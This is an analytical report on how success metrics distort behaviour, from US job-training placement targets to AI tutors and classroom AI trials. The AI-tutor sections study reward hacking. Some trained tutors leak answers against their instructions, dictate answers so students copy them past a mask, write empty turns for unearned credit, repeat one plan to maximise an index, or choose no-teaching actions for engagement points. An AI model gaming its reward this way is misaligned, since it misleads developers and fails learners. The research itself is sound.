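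To keep clients in work, staff had to find out what might make clients lose their jobs, such as a missing childminder or a broken-down car. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that success metrics give no reason to study failure. A placement target led centres to look for the causes of failure and address them, but only for as long as the result counted. The centres' scores still recorded only work and wages, so what caseworkers learned about clients' problems did not enter the official figures.

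Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, so that staff cannot prepare for a known date. They see the rule changes as trial and error, in which officials discover how people can manipulate a measure only after putting it into use. The programme that replaced JTPA in 2000 extended the follow-up to six months and compared earnings before and after training. That comparison is also flawed, because people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings would have recovered somewhat without training.

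#### Did placement predict lasting gains?

This manoeuvring might be tolerable if quick placements went with large long-run gains. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith consider that question in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, weighing the benefits of such measures against their drawbacks.

Heckman and colleagues' 2002 study used data from the JTPA experiment, which randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could enrol and a control group that could not do so for 18 months. They sorted people into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and work status. For each subgroup, they estimated how much the programme had added to earnings and employment after 18 and 30 months, then checked whether the subgroups with the best official results had gained the most.

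Many of the relationships between the performance measures and earnings gains were negative, and the others were usually weak. In one comparison, hourly wages on leaving the programme accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in earnings gains. The main exception was employment 13 weeks after leaving, which went with somewhat larger earnings gains among men. Estimates for small groups are noisy, which would make even a good measure look weaker than it is, but noise alone would not tend to produce negative results. Of five earlier studies of training programmes, three were also strongly negative and two were mixed.

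The likely explanation is that a placement rate measures where clients end up, while the goal is to improve on where they would have been without training. Suppose training raises one client's earnings from $20,000 to $20,500 and another's from $5,000 to $9,000. The second client gains eight times as much, but the first looks better on every official measure. Training can also lead people to further study, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

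Using a measure as a target can weaken it further. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, compared how closely a public organisation's performance measure tracked its true goal before and after the measure came into use. The correlation fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. In the Netherlands, the government moved from paying job-placement firms partly by results to paying entirely by results. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that placements increased among people who were already fairly employable, but their jobs did not last longer. They also found that firms favoured clients who were easier to place, known as cream-skimming, with little effect on overall outcomes.

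### Advertised rates and the new federal thresholds

Schools can also use placement rates to sell courses. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued an order against BloomTech, a for-profit coding school formerly called Lambda School. Students paid for courses by promising the school a share of their future income. BloomTech advertised that 71 to 86 percent of its students found jobs within six months of graduating, but it reported rates closer to 50 percent to investors, and in some cases as low as 30 percent. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, publicly claimed 100 percent placement for one group of students and later admitted privately that the group had one student. The order permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years.

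The BloomTech case concerned whether the job placement rate it advertised was true. The company could improve that figure without selecting students or timing their exits. Even an accurate rate would not have shown applicants why half of the graduates had no job.

The Workforce Pell rules now tie public funding to similar measures, with 70 percent standards for both completion and placement. Like the early JTPA measures, the placement standard records whether people have jobs, not whether training helped them get one. A fixed date for checking employment gives staff less choice over when to count. But the thresholds are the same everywhere, whereas JTPA adjusted for weak local job markets and disadvantaged clients, so programmes may have a stronger reason to favour applicants who are already likely to finish and find work.

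It is too early to know how programmes will respond. Even a student who began an eight-week course when the rules took effect in July 2026 will not enter the placement count until early 2027. A programme can calculate both rates without recording why anyone left or failed to find work. One with a 68 percent completion rate has good reason to find out why students leave, but it could also reach 70 percent by turning away a few applicants who look unlikely to finish.

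## What do AI tutors learn when they are trained against a score?

The caseworkers in Corpus Christi favoured the neediest applicants even though their placement target rewarded the opposite. An AI tutor in training has no such wishes, so any good behaviour that its reward omits has to come from the language model the developers started with. AI tutors are also easier to study than caseworkers, because researchers can train the same program on several rewards and read every conversation.

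*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models and found an explicit student model in only 20. In 14 of those, the student model influenced what the tutor did next. Tutors without a student model can still react to mistakes they read in the conversation. Whether training improves these reactions depends on the reward.

### Rewarding solved problems

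The obvious reward is whether the student can solve the problem after the lesson. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model as a tutor on this reward, with a second language model as the simulated student. It used 10,000 mathematics problems for training and 500 for testing, each of which the student could solve alone between 1 and 60 percent of the time. After a conversation of at most 16 turns, the student attempted the same problem eight times with the whole conversation still in its context.

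The tutor's reward was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of the eight attempts that were correct. Another language model judged each conversation four times, twice for leaked answers and twice for teaching style. r_ped is 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a rejected conversation.

Suppose the tutor states the answer and the student then gets all eight attempts right. The judge rejects the conversation, so it scores 1 − λ. If the tutor gives hints instead and the student gets five of the eight attempts right, the conversation scores 0.625. When λ is zero, stating the answer scores higher. Giving hints scores higher only once λ exceeds 0.375.

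For each problem, the researchers simulated eight conversations for the tutor to learn from, and they repeated the training with several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
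| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty for revealing answers tripled answer leakage, even though the tutor's instructions prohibited it. Leaking the answer is a shortcut because it works equally well whether the student misread the question, chose the wrong method or made an arithmetic error. A tutor rewarded only for solved problems does not need to identify the student's mistake.

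The penalty removed most of the leakage but did not make the tutor better at finding mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested the tutor on MathTutorBench, a separate set of standard tasks for tutoring programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for locating a student's mistake was 0.39 before training and 0.35 or 0.36 afterwards, at each of the three penalty weights they tested on this benchmark. Its score for correcting the mistake stayed between 0.04 and 0.07. A version trained to imitate accepted conversations scored higher on both tasks, at 0.45 and 0.10, but became worse at solving problems itself.

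The leakage that remained at high penalty weights is harder to explain. With λ at 1 or more, a rejected conversation can never score higher than an accepted one, however many attempts succeed. The tutor still leaked solutions in 18.4 percent of test conversations at λ = 1 and in 15.1 percent at λ = 1.25. Training covered only about a fifth of the problems, so the tutor may not have finished adjusting. The test conversations were also checked by a model from a different family than the training judge, and it may have counted as leaks some that the training judge would have accepted.

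One conversation in the paper suggests how much such checks can miss. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present it as an example of good guidance by the tutor trained at λ = 0.75. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor wrongly tells the student that the correct answer is 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating 81.

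### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) attribute the trouble to how the student is tested. If the student is tested on the same problem and can still see the tutor's words, the tutor can raise measured learning by stating the answer, and a penalty is then needed to counteract that incentive. They changed the test in two ways.

The first change was to use a transfer test. For example, the tutor might help with finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The test problem is then to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. The method is the same, but remembering the first answer doesn't help. Macina and colleagues built 8,671 such pairs by having a language model rewrite existing problems. They kept a rewritten problem only if the model reached its original answer again when it solved the problem from scratch.

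The second change, masking, replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)" before the test and leaves only the student's side of the conversation. The student still has any notes they wrote, such as how to split a number into its prime factors, but not the explanations they only read.

The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

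If a student solves the new problem in 25 percent of attempts before the lesson and 50 percent after it, the student has made a third of the possible improvement, so the tutor earns a reward of 0.33. If the student gets worse, the tutor loses the difference between the two rates. Long-winded turns also reduce the reward.

Macina and colleagues also added two gates, pass-or-fail checks by a language-model judge. A conversation that fails either one scores −0.2, whatever the student learned. It fails one gate if the tutor gives away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything or hiding the decisive step inside a question. It fails the other if the tutor makes a factual error, leaves a student's mistake uncorrected, or tries to make the student repeat dictated text.

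#### Why the tutor still gave answers away

The gates made the tutor less likely to hand over the solution, even though doing so no longer helps its score under the new test. Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small tutor with one part of the reward missing. With the full reward, the tutor handed over the solution in 31 percent of test dialogues. Without the gates, it did so in 61 percent, yet the simulated student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 compared with 0.25.

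On the new test, the student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it from the tutor. Giving away the answer therefore earned the tutor the same reward as teaching, and the tutor had no incentive to stop doing it. Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". A shortcut can survive training even if it only scores as well as good teaching.

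The mask can fail when the student writes down what the tutor has just said. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put it in the student's own notes. Others wrote turns with almost no content and received credit for progress the student would have made alone. The rule against dictated text addresses the copied answers.

Testing the student on a new problem and masking also seem to matter, though the evidence for masking is weaker. When the researchers tested the student on the original problem instead, the tutor gave away solutions in 47 percent of dialogues. Without masking, it did so in only 13 percent, but more than a quarter of its turns reached the student blank and so could not reveal anything. The comparison uses only one training run per version, at one model size.

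The near-identical gains also suggest that such a tutor has little incentive to find out what a student got wrong. In the same tests, tutors that gave away the solution in 83 to 93 percent of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent ones, so much of the gain evidently came from the student's own attempts. If careful teaching adds so little to the reward, careful diagnosis can't add much either. Macina and colleagues report that training improved the tutors' teaching style on MathTutorBench while preserving their accuracy at diagnosing mistakes, so the improvement was mainly in how they taught.

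Leakage rates from different studies are not comparable. The untrained model behind the 2025 tutor leaked 29.3 percent of solutions according to that study's judge and 93 percent according to the later study's judge. The instructions for both the tutor and the judge differed between the studies, but a gap that large means a low leakage rate is hard to interpret without knowing how leakage was defined.

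Other developers use similar checks. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor for groups of medical students and gave a large negative reward to any response with a critical medical error or a malformed structure. These failures fell from 8–12 percent of early attempts to under 2 percent. Such checks work well when a judge can reliably recognise the failure, as with a malformed response, but it is harder to decide whether a hint gave too much away.

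#### What one-problem lessons leave out

The largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained, with 27 billion parameters, changed how it taught in ways the reward did not specify. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of its moves, which makes sense under masking because the student's written reasons remain available in the test. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent, as expected given the gate against handing over solutions.

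The tutor's requests for the student to work independently fell to zero. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that the learner needs less of it later, a practice called fading. Fading can slow a student down on the current problem but help with later ones. Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test on one similar problem, so it was over before fading could have improved the tutor's score.

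The result resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher who neglects thinking skills when a bonus depends on basic ones. Here, the neglected task could in principle be measured. A developer could give the simulated student a series of problems, allow less help on each one, and reward the tutor only for the student's result on the last. Training would take longer, and it would be harder to work out which actions deserved credit because more turns would separate them from the reward.

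### Changing the simulated student

All these rewards depend on how the simulated student responds. *StudentSim* (2026) reports a small test of how much this matters. The researchers trained the same chess tutor against two rewards, one based on their own simulated student and the other on GPT-5.4 playing a student. Human raters preferred the tutor trained with the researchers' simulator for accuracy, guidance and personalisation. The tutor trained against GPT-5.4 averaged 3.08 out of 5 for guidance and 2.42 for personalisation.

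The simulated student may not account for the whole difference, because the winning reward also included two separate scores of the tutor's explanations. That reward was designed to improve teaching for students in general, so it did not directly reward the tutor for working out what a particular student needed.

Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained against a single simulated student can learn shortcuts that work only on that student. Comparing tutors within the same simulation would not reveal these shortcuts. Only 10 of the 88 studies they reviewed measured learning in people, and one of those 10 measured transfer or later retention.

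### Rewarding a teaching rubric

Developers can reward the tutor for teaching well, as judged by a rubric, instead of measuring the student. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tested this in *The learner who does not learn*, using a rubric for adapting lessons to the learner. Adapting lessons is close to what a model of failure is for, since it requires the tutor to treat different learners differently.

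Their tutor reads a short description of an invented learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, such as how much support to give, and each decision has four options. Tables based on theories of learning give every option a score from −1 to +1, depending on the learner's prior knowledge, stage of learning, setting, goal and subject. The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index is the average of the 25 scores:

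index = (1/25) × Σ s_d(x_id, c)

In this formula, x_id is the option chosen for decision d in activity i, s_d is the score from the tables for that decision, and c describes the learner.

The description c is the same for all five activities, and no part of the formula compares one activity with another, so the plan with the highest index can be found one decision at a time. The option that scores highest for the first activity also scores highest for the other four, so that plan repeats the same choices five times.

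Suppose the four levels of support, from most to least, score 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6 for a beginner. A plan with full support throughout averages 0.8. A plan that gives full support twice and then reduces it one level at a time averages 0.24. The second plan may be much better teaching, but it scores lower because the index is calculated as if the learner were still the same beginner after four activities. More accurate tables might change which level scores highest, but repeating that level throughout would still give the highest average.

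#### The index rises and the ratings fall

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial language model, write plans for 2,000 invented learners. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters are public, on 589 cases, using the plan with the highest possible index as the target answer in each. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated plans from before and after this correction, without knowing what had changed.

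For the 30 learners whose original plans had the lowest index, the average index rose from +0.05 to +0.42. The educators' average rating of the same cases fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight plans that the researchers left unchanged stayed about the same (4.39, then 4.51), so the educators had not simply become stricter.

The educators noticed the repetition. Two people coded their written comments on the weakest aspect of each plan, and found complaints about monotony in 19 to 25 percent of comments on the corrected plans and at most 3 percent of comments on the original plans. The average rating was 2.2 when a comment mentioned monotony and 3.2 when it did not.

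That 3.2 is still well below 4.46, so repetition may not explain the whole fall. The corrected plans also had worse descriptions, which were shorter and hardly mentioned the learner. The researchers had built their training examples from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions from it word for word. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the generic descriptions and the repeated choices. A fair test would keep the repeated choices but let the model describe them in its own words.

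The "before" and "after" plans also came from different models. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored close to Gemini on the index and repeated itself about as often, but no educator rated its plans.

The study is limited as evidence about Goodhart's law because it does not show a good measure becoming unreliable when a model is trained against it. The index had no visible connection with the educators' ratings even before training. The 30 plans with the lowest index and the 8 with the highest received nearly the same average rating, and 90 percent of all ratings were 4 or 5. The original plans may all have been too competent for the educators to distinguish, or the index may have measured something the educators did not value.

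The researchers also calculated the highest-scoring plans themselves and trained the model to copy them, so the model did not discover the repetition by itself. The result therefore shows what this kind of rubric rewards most. A tutor trained by trial and error might repeat less, although the formula would still reward it for repeating more.

#### One choice for every learner

The repetition carried over to 200 learners the model had not seen in training. Every plan repeated the same choices across all five activities, and the average index was 0.42, compared with 0.30 before fine-tuning.

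One of the five decisions is what kind of mental work each activity requires. Before fine-tuning, the model used all four options across the 200 learners. Afterwards, it prescribed repeated practice for all of them, regardless of what they knew or what stage they had reached. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall measure of adaptation still rose because of gains on the other four decisions.

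Missing information is a more likely cause of that loss than the reward, since treating everyone alike lowered the score for the decision. The right option depended partly on the learner's stage, and neither language model could identify the stage from the descriptions much better than chance. A simple text classifier couldn't either, which suggests that the descriptions contained very little information about it. A better reward cannot supply that information, just as it cannot distinguish the two groups of leavers whose records look identical.

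#### Attempts to repair the rubric

The researchers tried a gentler correction that changed only one decision per training example and kept the original variety elsewhere. It raised the index from 0.185 to at most 0.25 on the training cases, compared with 0.40 for the full correction. Most of the full correction's improvement in the index therefore came from repetition.

They also rescored the existing plans assuming that the learner makes progress, moving up a stage every two activities and having a sound basic understanding from the third activity onwards. Repeating every choice was now the best plan in only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of learner and situation. But the corrected plans still scored slightly higher on the rescored index, at 0.34 against 0.27. With faster or slower progress, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.15, and the plans that the educators had liked never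 scored clearly higher.

This test shows that the new index would have failed to detect the problem. Because the corrected model had trained on the old index, the test does not show what training on the new one would produce.

#### Rules for benchmarks

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz draw rules from their findings for anyone who builds a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI tutors. The simplest is to publish the answer that would get the highest possible score. If that answer is one activity repeated five times, nobody should train a tutor on the benchmark. This check takes almost no work and would have exposed the fault in their own index before any training.

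Another rule is to measure adaptation as a difference. The benchmark would present two learners who differ in only one respect and score how the tutor's decisions change between them. For example, both might be starting the same algebra course with the same amount of time to study, but only one understands fractions. A tutor that gave both the same plan would show no adaptation, even if the plan looked sensible. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to testing whether a tutor distinguishes between causes of failure.

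The benchmark's developers should first check that the descriptions contain the facts that determine the right answer. They should also ask the tutor separately to identify the learner's situation, so they can tell whether it misread the situation or understood it and made a bad decision. They should score whether a sequence progresses, and report measures such as repetition alongside the main score without counting them in it. Human raters should see some deliberately poor plans, because they barely distinguish between plans that all look good.

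Some researchers already follow part of this advice in newer rewards. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language-model judge that reads the whole conversation, along with a record of what the simulated student understood as it went on. Tutors get no reward for an incomplete lesson. In ratings by a separate language model, the trained tutor's score for avoiding leaks rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its score for adapting to the student from 60.9 to 73.5.

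The repetition argument does not apply directly to this reward, because a judge that reads the whole lesson can mark down a tutor for repeating itself. The reward also depends on whether the tutor's help suits what the student understands, so finding that out can raise the tutor's score. But nobody can calculate which conversation such a judge would score highest, so developers cannot inspect the best answer in advance as they could with the index.

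### Rewarding engagement

Teaching apps can always measure how much their learners do. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studies a practice sequencer rewarded for this engagement. In the main simulation, the reward includes a bonus for novelty and a penalty for difficulty, but nothing for whether the learner masters the material.

In one small simulation, a learner had five steps to master five topics in order. At each step, the tutoring program could choose an action that earned 1 point and taught nothing, or a topic that earned 0.6 points and had an 80 percent chance of teaching the learner something new. When trained on points alone, the program chose the action that taught nothing 93 percent of the time.

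Olukola and Rahimi's main remedy is a prerequisite constraint. The program may offer topic v only if

K(u) ≥ θ for every prerequisite u of v

K(u) is the learner's estimated mastery of topic u, from 0 to 1, and θ is a threshold, set at 0.7 in the larger simulations. Any topic with a prerequisite below the threshold has a probability of zero. The program therefore cannot offer calculus exercises to a learner whose estimated mastery of algebra is 0.5, however engaging the exercises are. As the learner improves, more topics become available.

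This rule prevents the program from moving on too early, but not from staying too long on exercises the learner has already mastered. Olukola and Rahimi therefore add limits on stalled progress, undemanding activities and engagement without mastery. During training, the penalty for exceeding a limit grows until the program stays within it. In the five-topic example, the full method reduced the empty action from 93 to 30 percent of choices, though results varied widely between runs.

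When the empty action was blocked only after training, the program never used it but earned fewer points, 2.94 compared with 3.54, because it had spent its training on the shortcut and had not learned what to do without it.

The prerequisite constraint gives the program a simple model of one kind of failure, the missing prerequisite. The designers supplied that model because the engagement reward did not train the program to develop one. The constraint does not distinguish a learner who is doing well from one who lacks time, or from one who has the prerequisites but misunderstands the new topic.

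#### Two platforms, two definitions of mastery

Olukola and Rahimi also looked for engagement without learning in real student records from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform. They counted the interactions in which a student answered correctly but showed no gain in mastery. These made up 26.5 percent of 340,988 interactions on Junyi and 3.1 percent of 199,605 in XES3G5M.

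They attribute the difference to the students, who answered 65 percent of questions correctly on Junyi and 83 percent on XES3G5M. But only a correct answer can count as engagement without mastery, so XES3G5M had more opportunities for it. As a share of correct answers, the rates are about 41 percent on Junyi and 4 percent on XES3G5M, a slightly wider gap.

The way each dataset records mastery is a more likely explanation. Junyi raises a student's level from time to time, and a correct answer counts as progress only if it triggers such a rise. A student who needs several correct answers to reach the next level will produce several apparent failures to learn on the way. For XES3G5M, the researchers estimated mastery with a running average of correct answers:

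new K = 0.92 × old K + 0.08 × (1 if correct, 0 if not)

A correct answer raises this average unless it is already at 1. For example, one correct answer raises K from 0.5 to 0.54, whether the student understood the question, guessed or copied. Engagement without mastery is therefore rare on XES3G5M almost by definition. Neither percentage estimates how often students practised without learning. We also can't tell from the records whether training on engagement caused the pattern, because nobody compared the platforms with versions optimised for another goal.

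In simulations based on the two platforms, the full method raised estimated mastery gains by 18.3 percent on Junyi and 54.0 percent on XES3G5M compared with a program trained on engagement alone, while engagement fell by 3 and 7 percent. No students used the program. The XES3G5M result is hard to rely on because the engagement-only program's results there match those from an entirely invented course, to within rounding, on every measure reported for both. This is a strange coincidence, since the courses have different numbers of topics.

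Adding a penalty for poor learning to the reward made no difference in the larger simulations, even when Olukola and Rahimi varied its weight a hundredfold. They explain that each step adds so little mastery that the penalty has almost nothing to act on. They conclude that designers should restrict what a tutor may do instead of adjusting its reward. The results for the maths tutors suggest a narrower conclusion, since a penalty sharply reduced leakage there. The judge could detect that fault within a single conversation, whereas mastery builds up slowly over many exercises.

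A tutor with restricted choices still depends on a proxy, because the prerequisite constraint relies on estimated mastery. Olukola and Rahimi added random errors to the estimates and found that performance hardly changed. Systematic errors would be more serious. With the running average used for XES3G5M, fifteen correct answers in a row raise a learner's estimated mastery from zero to above the 0.7 threshold, even if hints supplied every answer.

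## Do finished work and practice scores show that students using AI have learned?

Human students, unlike simulated ones, have their own reasons to want answers from an AI tutor, because homework earns marks and copying saves time. Their practice scores can therefore rise while they learn less, as happened in a field experiment in Turkey.

### Practice with AI and an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school. In the autumn term of 2023, about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice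 problem.

The researchers divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was instructed to help with the current problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

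The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each tutor. Adding them together produces these results, where 1 is full marks:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent. Its guardrails prevented the harm seen with GPT Base, but its small effect on exam scores was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A school that saw only the practice scores would conclude that both tutors worked.

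Practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades. If practice makes up more than about 28 percent of the combined grade, GPT Base raises the grade even though it makes pupils do worse on their own. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

Both tutors also narrowed the spread of practice scores, but neither had a significant effect on the spread of exam scores. A teacher who relied on practice scores would therefore have found it harder to identify the weakest pupils before they had to work alone.

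Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?" The researchers also checked whether the program had harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods, since it answered only 51 percent of the practice problems correctly when asked for the answer. If so, exam scores should have fallen most on problems resembling the ones it got wrong. They found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, which were by far the most common, and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors.

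On problems that GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 0.36, more than twice its average effect. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copy from them should get even higher practice scores, whether or not they learn anything.

The experiment covered one school, and pupils sat each exam straight after practising, so it does not show how long the loss lasted.

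### Scores with and without supervision

Ordinary coursework has no control group, but researchers can compare work done under supervision with work done alone. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, using records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform used by more than four million students a year. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

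One study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 percent in high school and 9.0 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot. Response times on a college placement test showed the same kind of fall when students took it unsupervised, but not when someone watched them.

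Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent on supervised tests but rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones. For a question that 60 percent of students used to get right, this would mean 53 percent under supervision and 74 percent without it. A college looking only at unsupervised results would think its applicants were getting better at word problems.

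Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. The study-time records and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so the data cannot link one student's copying to that student's later mistakes. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, as the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Still, few explanations other than AI use would account for results getting worse under supervision and better without it.

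Copied answers also distort the estimate of a student's knowledge that ALEKS uses to choose exercises. A learner who doesn't understand fractions but copies the answers from a chatbot leaves much the same record as one who understands them. The platform may then move the learner who copied on to harder topics instead of detecting the gap.

### What a completed course shows

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* pointed out in 2024 that most online courses have no assessment supervised in person. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, which found that 20 percent relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it, so a college can't detect AI use simply by asking.

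A student who copies from a chatbot still has to read the assignment page and paste in the answers. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser and carry out a series of steps, can do even that for the student. A student could give an agent a login and have it open the lessons, take the quizzes, post in the discussion forum and submit the essays. An agent that can use a mouse may also be able to manipulate a plot, which would make graph problems a less reliable comparison. The ALEKS data include only times and answers, so they cannot show how often students use agents this way.

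When an AI agent does a student's coursework, the completion record shows that the account met the course's requirements, even if the student read nothing. Log-ins and time spent, which a college might use as a check, would also record the agent's activity.

With an AI agent, the learner takes the shortcut, whereas in earlier cases the school or the tutor did. In the course where 25 of the 30 students who left lacked a prerequisite and 5 lacked time, all 30 could use an agent to finish, and completion would rise from 70 to 100 percent. The college would then have no list of leavers to ask what went wrong. A supervised final exam would show that many of the 30 had not learned the material, but not which of the two problems each one had.

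### Trials that measured later results

Access to AI can improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that it did so in timed assignments on unfamiliar material. Students with AI spent as long learning as those without it, but spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews other encouraging trials. In one, a purpose-built tutor roughly doubled Harvard students' gains on a physics test given straight after the lesson. In another, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores in Ghanaian schools by about 0.36 standard deviations.

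Most of these trials were short, and several prompted students to start a conversation with the tutor. Three larger trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary courses and lessons, and each measured success differently.

#### Final grades in Maryland

The University of Maryland built an AI study assistant and tested it in autumn 2025, before deciding whether to offer it to all its students. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their course websites, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). Instructors selected the materials the assistant drew on and could set it to teach directly or to tutor.

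Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without. Recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Homework scores did not improve and may have fallen, so unlike the practice scores in Turkey, they did not hide a loss.

The result is less secure than the number of students suggests. Across all the courses, the fall in grades was 0.27 standard deviations. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, puts it at 0.29 and reports that it misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, put the doubt in the title of a commentary, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*

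The assistant's low use makes the size of the effect hard to explain. Only 15 percent of students in the study used it, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant and it affected only them, their grades would have to fall by 1.8 standard deviations to produce the average fall of 0.27. With twice as many users, their grades would still have to fall by 0.9. Either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, perhaps because their instructors taught differently, or chance differences between the groups account for part of the fall.

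Chance can affect this comparison because instructors set the grades. If the 15 instructors with the assistant happened to mark more strictly, all their students would get lower grades, and adding students per instructor would not correct this. Comparing sections of the same course helps, but two instructors may still mark the same course differently.

Final grades also depend on both what students know and whether they hand in their work, so the fall in participation could have lowered grades even if students understood just as much. The estimated losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to college, which indicates who may have been harmed but not how. Giving all students the same supervised exam, marked by people who did not know which students had access, would have separated learning from the other influences on grades. The university is still holding off on a wider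 release.

#### Benchmark tests in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran their own trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other mathematics software.

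The study measured pupils' scores on MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives every pupil each term. Pupils assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and about 0.08 in the second year. Earlier research found similar gains for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

The test scores cannot show how much Khanmigo contributed, because pupils received it together with a new practice site. The test gives separate scores for four areas of mathematics, including geometry and statistics, so a teacher can see where a pupil is weak but not why.

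Khanmigo could have diagnosed pupils' errors, but the message records from the second year show that most pupils rarely told it enough to do so. Although 96 percent of pupils wrote to it at least once, the median pupil sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days. That pupil messaged it in just 17 percent of the sessions where they got a question wrong. Only 14.5 percent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

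#### An independent test in Sierra Leone

The largest gain came from a trial with much heavier use. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's AI model Gemini, in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. A separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

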